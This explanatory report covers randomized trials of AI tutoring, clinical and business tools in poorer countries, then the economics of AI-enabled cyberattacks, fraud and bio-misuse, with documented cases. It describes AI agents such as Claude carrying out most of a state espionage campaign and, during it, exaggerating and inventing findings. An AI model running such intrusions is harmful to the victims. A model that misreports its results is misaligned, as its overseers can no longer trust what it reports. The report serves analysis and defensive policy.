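Field trials can show whether access to AI helps people learn more, earn more or get better care. In a randomized trial, researchers use a lottery to decide who gets the AI, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the AI or from something provided with it.

The table lists four of the trials run in low- and middle-income countries, starting with the two published in 2026. The older two used GPT-4, which much cheaper models have since surpassed.

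| Trial | Dates | Model | Participants | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, math lessons | October to December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | 1,763 students | Ordinary math lessons | Math scores up 0.26 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.49) |
| Kenya, clinics | April to July 2025 | GPT-4o | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians | The same records system without AI | Odds of treatment failure 23% lower (45% lower to 8% higher) |
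| Nigeria, after-school English | June to July 2024 | GPT-4, through Microsoft Copilot | 1,328 students, of whom 759 took the final test | No program | English scores up 0.24 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.37) |
| Kenya, business advice | May to November 2023 | GPT-4 | 640 business owners | No AI adviser | No clear average effect |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A standard deviation measures how spread out test scores are. A gain of about 0.25 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

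### Tutoring in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 48 classes at 12 government-supported schools. For eight weeks, half of the classes in each school and grade used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in two of their four weekly math periods. This mode mostly responds with guiding questions, and 2% of its messages gave a direct solution. The other classes kept their usual lessons, and both groups spent the same time on math.

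The estimate of 0.26 standard deviations depends on an adjustment for earlier scores. The Gemini classes started slightly behind the others, and without the adjustment their lead at the end was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.14, which could easily be due to chance. Such adjustments are normal practice, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. Still, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to half a standard deviation. Google was testing its own product, although an outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

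Stronger students gained more. By the trial's figures, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, compared with about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Eighth graders gained about 0.35, while seventh graders did slightly worse with Gemini than without it.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested an after-school program in Nigeria. Students aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab, working in pairs with Copilot on topics from the English curriculum. Students offered the program scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's ordinary English exam. That exam covered the whole year's material, so the program didn't just prepare students for its own test.

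Of the students who won a place, 64% took the final test, compared with 50% of those who did not win one. If the missing students differed between the groups, the comparison would be skewed. De Simone and colleagues therefore recalculated the effect twice, dropping first the highest and then the lowest scores from the group with fewer missing students, and it stayed positive both times. The result depends heavily on one school, which had a third of the students. Without that school, the effect on the total score, which included questions about AI and digital skills, falls from 0.31 to 0.16, and the confidence interval just includes zero.

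According to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025), the bank's analysts have since used the study's data and code to reproduce the published numbers, but they did not repeat the experiment.

### A second opinion for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed an officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer said she would have missed it on any other day.

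*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports an early study by OpenAI and Penda of 39,849 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

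Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment can reverse the comparison because the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 of 353 patients, and at another they saw 90 of 675. The adjustment may well be right, but chance could also explain the lower odds.

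Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and confirming a small one would take a much bigger trial.

The tool improved the written record. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so better notes don't prove better care. Such copying may also explain part of the fall in errors in the earlier study, if its reviewers relied on the notes.

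Officers also ignored much of the advice. The reviewers looked at 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was not justified in 72% of cases. A better model wouldn't necessarily help much, because officers were already not using good advice.

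### Business advice by WhatsApp

The Kenyan business trial came closest to testing the effect of access alone. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, owners of small businesses, such as car washes and food stalls, received a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp, the messaging app most Kenyans already use. Four-fifths of the owners had never tried generative AI. They could ask it anything and choose whether to follow its advice.

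*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, found that an AI adviser's average effect on revenues and profits was too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier version by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that owners whose businesses were already doing well did just over 15% better with the adviser, while those who had been doing poorly did about 8% worse.

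If the two groups were about equal in size, each percentage comes from comparing roughly 160 businesses with 160 others, so neither figure is precise. The gap between them is more reliable than the exact numbers, partly because the tutoring trials show a similar pattern. In Nigeria, students with better earlier grades and those from better-off homes gained more.

Otis and colleagues found that the weaker owners asked similar questions to the stronger ones and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. The owners needed some expertise to use the AI well, which weakens the hope that cheap AI will make up for missing expertise. Better models might give advice that is harder to misapply, but the trial can't show whether they would.

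### How much of the gain came from the model?

The tutoring trials measured the effect of whole programs. In Nigeria, teachers took a three-day course and then supervised every session, using written lesson guides that included prompts for Copilot to act as a tutor. Other staff tracked attendance and the internet connection. All the schools had computer labs, and only the 52% of eligible students who volunteered could enter the lottery.

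The comparison group did not get the program, which included up to 18 extra hours of English. De Simone and colleagues credit the program as a whole for the gains. They doubt that the extra time with teachers explains them, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little. They suggest a future trial with a group that gets teachers but no AI.

The design of the Sierra Leone trial rules out more of these explanations. Both groups had the same math hours, and the researchers trained all the teachers before assigning the groups at random. But the Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, worked in pairs, and followed a set sequence of introduction, pair work, discussion and summary. Each school had a full-time monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. To isolate the model's effect, the other classes would have needed the same equipment and lesson plan, with something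 other than Gemini on the screen.

De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school program in India that used older adaptive software, without generative AI, and raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations in math and 0.23 in Hindi over four and a half months. These gains are roughly similar to those from the chatbots, though the Indian students had much longer. Generative AI may still be easier to introduce, because a school doesn't have to buy software or build a bank of questions.

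The best test of what the model adds comes from the United States. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students who practiced math on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy practice without AI. The tutor was one click away, and 96% of students tried it, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and mostly sent bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts.

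Newer models haven't obviously produced larger gains. The Sierra Leone trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro, which are much stronger than the 2024 version of GPT-4 used in Nigeria, but the effect was about the same. This is weak evidence that the model's ability was not the main limit on gains, because the countries, subjects and comparison groups differed.

### What the tokens cost

The Nigerian program cost about $48 per student, including about $15 for developing the lesson materials. The World Bank estimates the marginal cost of another student at $9. The program used Copilot for free in 2024, so later cuts in model prices couldn't have made it cheaper.

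Even at list prices, the tokens would have cost very little. If each pair of students had sent a message every minute for all 18 hours, with the model reading 2,000 tokens and writing 400 each time, the cost would have been about 48 cents per student at the price of GPT-5.6 Luna after its July 2026 cut. That is 1% of the program's cost. Students in Sierra Leone wrote far less. They and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages in total, which on the same assumptions would cost about 6 cents for each student in the Gemini classes, or about $1.15 at prices twenty times as high. Google and Fab AI's results don't include the cost of the devices, training and monitors, which must have been much larger.

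The model cost Penda 4 cents per patient, about 1% of the $3.71 that the average patient in the AI group spent on antibiotics. Patients in that group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics than the others, so the savings may have covered the cost of the tokens, though not necessarily that of the software and staff behind the tool. If the estimated reduction of five failures per 1,000 patients is real, preventing one failure costs about $8 in tokens.

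Price matters for a tool like this, which runs automatically at every visit. At ten times the price, the model would have cost 40 cents per patient, more than the savings on antibiotics. Cheaper tokens let an organization such as Penda add AI to a system that already works, but a clinic without electronic records and trained staff would need those first.

### When AI gets in the way of learning

In an experiment in Türkiye, high-school students practiced math with GPT-4. Business Today's *48% better in practice, 17% lower in tests* reports that those who used an ordinary chat interface did 48% better during practice but scored 17% lower on a later test without the AI. De Simone and colleagues note that results were better when the chatbot was instructed to protect learning, for instance by holding back answers.

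The ordinary interface is much closer to what a student gets from a free app. *AI for social good*, from J-PAL, a research center that runs trials of antipoverty programs, raises the same doubt about apps that solve photographed math problems, since students may simply copy the answers. The Turkish trial had only four sessions, so it can't show what a year of unsupervised use does, but a student with a free subscription and homework due has a strong temptation to copy answers.

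Another experiment suggests that structure helps. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most encouraging results on delayed tests when the AI was part of exercises that students had to master before moving on, though even those gains were only marginally significant.

### Do the benefits last?

Students in Nigeria took their final test at the end of the six-week program, and those in Sierra Leone at the end of the term. Penda's patients had 14 days of follow-up. The business owners had six months, the longest of the four, but the trial itself lasted six months.

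This makes the larger claims for these programs speculative. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the Nigerian program was worth 0.3 years of high-quality schooling if its effect lasts one year, and 0.9 if it lasts through the rest of secondary school. They put the benefits at 161 to 260 times the cost by assuming that six weeks of tutoring will raise wages by 14% throughout a 40-year career. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider research, found that AI tutors can help, but that there is especially little evidence on whether students retain what they learned or can apply it elsewhere.

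Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on the tool for years may lose some of their own skill, which a three-month trial would not detect.

### Does access by itself help?

A successful program is evidence that AI can help when teachers or clinics organize its use. Showing that cheap tokens spread benefits would also require evidence that people use AI, and use it well, without that help.

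Many students don't use the AI tools they are offered. Google and Fab AI note that voluntary use of new tools often stays around 5%, and were surprised when 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours requested. Those students had a teacher who put Gemini on the timetable. ALX, a company that trains young Africans in technology, offers its students a study assistant based on Claude. iAfrica's *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership* reports that about 22,900 of more than 200,000 students used it in the first year, with about three conversations each. The partners have not published learning results.

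*LLMersion* (2026), a paper on low-cost language tutoring, cites an earlier attempt to improve schools through access to computers alone, a randomized trial in 318 rural schools in Peru. The number of computers per student rose from 0.12 to 1.18, but math and language scores did not improve. The comparison with chatbots isn't exact, because a chatbot can answer students' questions and those laptops could not. But a school can receive either technology without changing what students do with it.

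The best evidence for lighter support comes from Ghana. *Experimental Evidence on the Impact of an AI-Math Tutor in Ghana* (2024) explains that many earlier tutoring programs needed computers and fast internet, which most West African students lack, whereas this tutor ran on WhatsApp. According to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, the trial ran from February to August 2023 with children aged 8 to 14, who had a phone for an hour a week to study math on their own. De Simone and colleagues report a gain of 0.36 standard deviations over children without the tutor. That is larger than the gain in either Nigeria or Sierra Leone, and the program involved much less teaching. However, the program supplied the phone and set aside the time, and the tutor offered only math.

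The stronger business owners in Kenya gained with even less help, so access alone probably benefits some people. On the current evidence, those who benefit are more likely to already have the education or experience to judge the answers. Adoption figures for free chatbots can't test this, because they don't distinguish students who learn from the chatbot from those who copy its answers.

A more direct test would be to give free subscriptions to a random group of people, with no training or supervision, and measure their grades or income a year later. India's phone companies could have run such a test cheaply by offering the plans to a random half of eligible customers first. They would also have needed to follow those customers after the free period ended, since some gains might disappear with the subscription.

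## Cyberattacks and fraud when AI is cheap

Criminals have a stronger reason than students to learn to use AI, because they profit directly when it works. Cheap AI could therefore change crime faster than it changes schools, but only if the price of AI was limiting criminals' use of it.

### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth trying when

chance of success × gain > model cost + all other costs

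Attackers also need time and servers, have the trouble of turning stolen data into cash, and risk prison. In the invented example below, each scam has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing in $500, so the expected gain is $0.50.

| | Expected gain | Other costs | Profit if the model costs $1 | Profit if the model costs $0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scam | $0.50 | $0.20 | -$0.70 | $0.25 |
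| Scam that needs a person's time | $0.50 | $5.00 | -$5.50 | -$4.55 |

The price cut makes the automated scam profitable. Someone who tries it 100,000 times earns $25,000 instead of losing $70,000 at the old price. The scam that needs a person's time would lose money even if tokens were free.

A price cut makes an attack newly profitable only if its expected gain, minus costs other than the model, is between the new model cost and the old one. For the automated scam, that difference is $0.30, between $0.05 and $1. Large attacks usually fall outside the range. Suppose an extortion attempt has an expected gain of $50,000, other costs of $20,000 and a token bill of $1,000. Its expected profit is already $29,000, and cutting the token bill to $50 adds only $950. Lower prices therefore matter most to attackers who make many small attempts with little human work.

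Attacks become unprofitable when the defense blocks a share of attempts greater than 1 − cost ÷ gain, a threshold derived in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026). With a $500 prize and a total cost of $1.20 per attempt, the defense can let through at most one attempt in about 417. At a cost of $0.25, it can let through only one in 2,000. A filter that misses one scam in 1,000 is therefore no longer good enough once the cost falls from $1.20 to $0.25.

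Attackers also pay a fixed cost to start using AI. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) includes this cost in a model of the contest between attackers and defenders. If setting up the software costs $10,000, an attacker who makes 100 attacks pays $100 per attack for setup, and one who makes 100,000 pays 10 cents. Free attack software lowers the fixed cost even if token prices stay the same.

When an attack needs human labor, cheap tokens also do little to help until a model can do that work. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that human labor was the main limit on cyberattacks, because there were far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. They expect AI to do much of the attackers' work, coach people without training, and make it harder for police to identify those responsible. These changes would make attacks easier, but they depend more on what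 models can do than on what tokens cost.

### What automated attacks cost in experiments

In 2024 Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4 public descriptions of 15 known software flaws, and it exploited 87% of them. Each run cost $3.52 and about 40% of runs succeeded, which gives $8.80 per success. They estimated that a human expert would need half an hour, which would cost $25 at $50 an hour. Without the descriptions the agent exploited only 7%, so it still relied mostly on being told what the flaws were.

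If the cost of that performance then fell 5-fold a year, roughly the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured on a science test, it would have reached about 35 cents after two years. The saving is trivial when the target is a company worth thousands of dollars to an attacker, but it matters for targets worth a dollar or two, which would not have been worth attacking at $8.80.

Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, allow a more direct test because researchers can calculate how much money a flaw exposes. In December 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a simulation in which GPT-5 agents examined 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. The agents used $3,476 of tokens and found two new flaws that would have yielded $3,694, a profit of $218, or 6% of the cost. With a margin that small, a slight change in token prices could determine whether an attack like this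 is profitable. Halving the token price would have raised the profit ninefold, to $1,956. The calculation leaves out the attacker's own time, which could easily have cost more than $218.

Conversations with potential victims were often the expensive part of fraud. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that scammers deliberately write implausible opening emails so that only the most gullible people answer. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who answer takes hours. A model that can hold these conversations removes much of the reason to be selective.

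At GPT-5.6 Luna's July price, a scam conversation of 200 messages of the length assumed earlier would cost about 18 cents, down from 88 cents before the price cut. A person paid $2 an hour who spends three hours on the same victim costs $6. Replacing that person would have saved more than $5 even at the old price, and the price cut saves another 70 cents. OpenAI trains Luna to refuse to run scams, so a scammer would probably need another model at a similar price.

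Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers in 2024. Personalized emails written by AI without human help got 54% of recipients to click the link, the same rate as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic control email. The researchers estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. But more clicks don't necessarily lead to more theft. Florêncio and Herley argued in 2012 that thieves already had more bank passwords than they could use, because few people were willing to receive stolen money and pass it on. Cheap AI wouldn't obviously make such people easier to find.

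### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. It calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

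Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. People chose the targets and decided which stolen data to keep.

Anthropic hasn't published what the campaign cost. A deliberately high guess is that it used 10 billion tokens, mostly cached. That mix cost roughly $2 per million tokens at GPT-5.5's list prices, so the bill would be about $20,000. A government that can employ a team of hackers can afford that, so the price of tokens probably hadn't been limiting the group.

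Claude's capability limited the operation more. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Their own skill seems to have mattered too, since Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The AI mainly let a skilled team cover more targets at once.

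### Attacks in 2026

In 2026 attackers began using free software that runs several AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Developers built these tools so companies could test their own defenses. The best known, Artex, works with many models. In an alert dated November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had used Artex since at least August against targets in finance, government, energy and health care, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

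Other cases come from developers and governments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes a break-in at an internet provider that Microsoft linked to a framework called CyberStrikeAI. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The last column of the table is inferred from how the attackers used the models.

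| Case | Known scale | Who paid for the tokens | Likely limit before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Companies whose access keys the attacker had stolen | Skill and working hours |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Data from about 200 customers of one software company, among other victims | Partly the victims | Working hours |
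| Suspected Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations targeted | Unknown | Working hours |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organizations targeted, and over a dozen possible new flaws found in a month | Unknown | Skill and model capability |
| Internet provider | Three servers in 13 minutes | Unknown | Unclear |
| Switzerland | Four of five attacks succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure | Unknown | Unclear |

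The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on other people's keys and paid nothing, so cheaper tokens do little to explain the campaign. A group in Iran developed malware on free Claude accounts, and stricter identity checks might have slowed the group down. Criminals also sell access to Claude through stolen accounts, so some attackers do pay. These buyers may want a lower price or be unable to open their own accounts.

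Large payoffs make token prices even less important. One Russian-speaking criminal wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data taken from a single victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. Skill was clearly the limit in that case.

The strongest evidence that price matters comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a clear increase in AI-driven attacks since September. The agency said the attackers' costs had fallen, largely because they could combine free frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) describes the activity as unsophisticated but fast and high in volume, the kind of attack for which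 the cost model predicts that price will matter.

The timing doesn't prove that price was the cause. DeepSeek released the cheap V4.1 Flash in September, but attackers had started using Artex only about a month earlier, and better models had been coming out all year. Any of these could have caused the rise, and the NCSC hasn't published what attackers spent.

The NCSC and the FBI also differ on whether the frameworks reduce the skill attackers need. The FBI said Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. The NCSC said the frameworks gave the typical attacker no new capability. Both could be right if the frameworks save experienced attackers time and let newcomers attack with less skill. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse up to March 2026 and found that how well users organized the AI's work, and no longer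 their technical skill, separated the dangerous ones from the rest. The security company ESET found that AI mainly sped up laborious tasks for advanced hacking groups, such as writing malware and building fake websites, the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT reported.

In some attacks, capability was clearly the limiting factor. Google found a framework that analyzes newly released software fixes to identify the flaws they repair, then attacks systems that haven't installed them. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google had never before seen attackers run the whole sequence without human involvement.

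The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so making Sol free wouldn't have helped an attacker there. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't show that a model could get past a capable security team.

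Cheap AI may also fail to help with the hardest part of a scheme, such as finding an audience. Anthropic banned an account that a French advertising agency had used to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. The agency saved money on writers, but hardly any real readers responded.

### Attacks that nobody reports

All of these cases come from attackers who were caught. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and it can see only what people do with Claude. Nobody can count the attacks run with open-weight models on people's own machines. The current frameworks are also "noisy" (they leave obvious traces), so quieter attacks are probably under-represented.

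Counts of the tools themselves are ambiguous because some must belong to companies testing their own systems. The security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

Broader totals don't yet show a surge in serious attacks. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A year earlier, it had helped with 429 and classed 204 as nationally significant. Serious incidents fell while AI became cheaper, although the NCSC may have changed how it classifies them, and the count stops just before the rise it reported from September.

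Researchers could test the effect of price better with data on victims than with data on attackers. If cheap tokens are causing new attacks, most of the extra victims should be small organizations that weren't worth attacking before, and the average ransom should fall. If better models are the cause, attacks on well-defended organizations should increase too.

### Biology, where tokens are a small part of the cost

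Biological weapons are the misuse AI developers worry about most, and token prices matter much less there. Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in February 2026 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those needed to rebuild a virus. In the trial, which took place in the summer of 2025, half the participants could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

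The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, completing the whole core sequence. About 5.2% of the AI group succeeded (roughly four people), compared with 6.6% of the others (roughly five). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. In a pooled analysis, its estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times that of the others, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

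Most of the AI group failed even though the AI model cost them nothing. They had to learn to handle cells and liquids correctly, and an outsider would also have to obtain equipment and materials. At Luna's July price, a thousand messages of the length assumed above cost about 90 cents, a negligible amount compared with the cost of even a basic laboratory. Someone who wants to cause deaths isn't seeking a profit, so the cost model applies only as a budget, and tokens would take up very little of it.

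Better models could still change the result, because the trial used models from mid-2025. It also tested complete beginners, and someone with laboratory training might gain more from the same advice. Anthropic has blocked people from using Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. These cases are evidence that some people try, but not that they would have succeeded.

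### Cheap AI in defense

Estimates of the harm from AI often leave out how AI helps defenders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates how much damage AI could add to cybercrime, assuming that defenders gain nothing from AI, which would make the result an upper bound. But it also assumes that the extra attacks are a fraction of today's number, and fully automated attacks could add more than that. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate.

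Defenders have had some measurable successes. In August 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched widely used open-source programs for flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. Murphy and Stone describe a bug in the SQLite database that human reviewers had missed and that Google found with AI and fixed before release.

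The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion from check fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. Falling token prices had little to do with this, because that was an older kind of AI that isn't priced by the token. Lower prices would help a bank that wants a language model to read every suspicious message, because it has to check millions of messages to find a few scams. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude to analyze the data from GTG-1002, but they didn't publish how much time it saved.

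Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) describes a future in which many flaws are found but the capacity to deal with them is scarce. Suppose a company's engineers can repair 20 flaws a week, and cheap AI raises the number they learn about from 15 to 150. They would repair 20 instead of 15 and leave 130 unrepaired. Cheaper tokens can add to this backlog, but to clear it the company needs more engineers, or AI that it trusts to make the repairs.

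*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them, and the attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks are very cheap, the defender should spend all the extra money on faster repair, which cuts its total cost by 38% compared with spending on discovery alone. When attacks cost 32 times as much, the basic defenses are enough to deter them. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the advice fits the 2026 attacks, most of which exploited familiar weaknesses.

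Many organizations are slow to fix security flaws. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. Such firms often escaped harm because attackers had better uses for their time. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax missed one old application when it installed an urgent fix, and about two months later attackers began stealing records on 148 million Americans through that application.

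Google says attackers can now turn a published fix into an attack within hours. Each fix therefore puts organizations that are slow to install it at risk. If cheap AI leads software companies to publish many more fixes, as the NCSC expects (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*), customers that update automatically will be safer, but those that take weeks could be worse off.

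Cheap tokens also make decoys less effective at draining an attacker's budget, though decoys are just as useful as warnings. The NCSC recommends planting them, for example as fake passwords, to reveal an intruder and waste an AI agent's time and budget. A decoy that makes an agent use a million mostly cached tokens would have cost the attacker $1.95 at GPT-5.5's list prices, but only 14 cents at DeepSeek's off-peak rate for V4-Pro in September.

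David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not mature enough to rely on. Small organizations may benefit first through their suppliers. A company whose software provider finds flaws with AI and installs the fixes itself gets better protection without hiring anyone. But suppliers no longer issue updates for some old systems, so the owners of those systems have to replace them or pay to bring them back under support (Security Affairs, *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*).

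## Claude Mythos Preview and the time before others catch up

Defenders have longer to repair their software if attackers can't yet use the models that find the flaws. Anthropic tried to give them this head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026 but did not release to the public.

### The jump in April

Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into exploits (code that uses a flaw to take control of a program) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed these flaws.

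The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes this as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one, because it has no active defenders or security software and its builders deliberately left a route through it.

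Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Epoch AI puts the initiative's size at more than $100 million. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), explains that the company expected other models to gain the same cyber capabilities. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain critical software to find its flaws before criminals could.

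### Rivals catch up

The first rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came out about two weeks later. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

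Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, was apparently the first open-weight model to finish the attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did worse on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best closed models gained full control through about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did not gain it through any.

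Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did much better on that test a month later. Z.ai delayed its release by two weeks for extra safety testing and gave selected partners access first, which Baptista and Chen of Reuters compared to Glasswing. After Z.ai released the weights, Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

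Those totals may not show how many different flaws each model could exploit. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview gained full control through 21 of the 41 flaws. If GLM-5.3 got ten attempts at each flaw, its 50 successes could have come from as few as five flaws. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set.

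By then, the closed models had improved further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two models broke into a network that was better protected than The Last Ones and had no planted route. A successful run typically cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The result somewhat overstates the models' ability, because a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

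### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of this pattern:

p = f(i)

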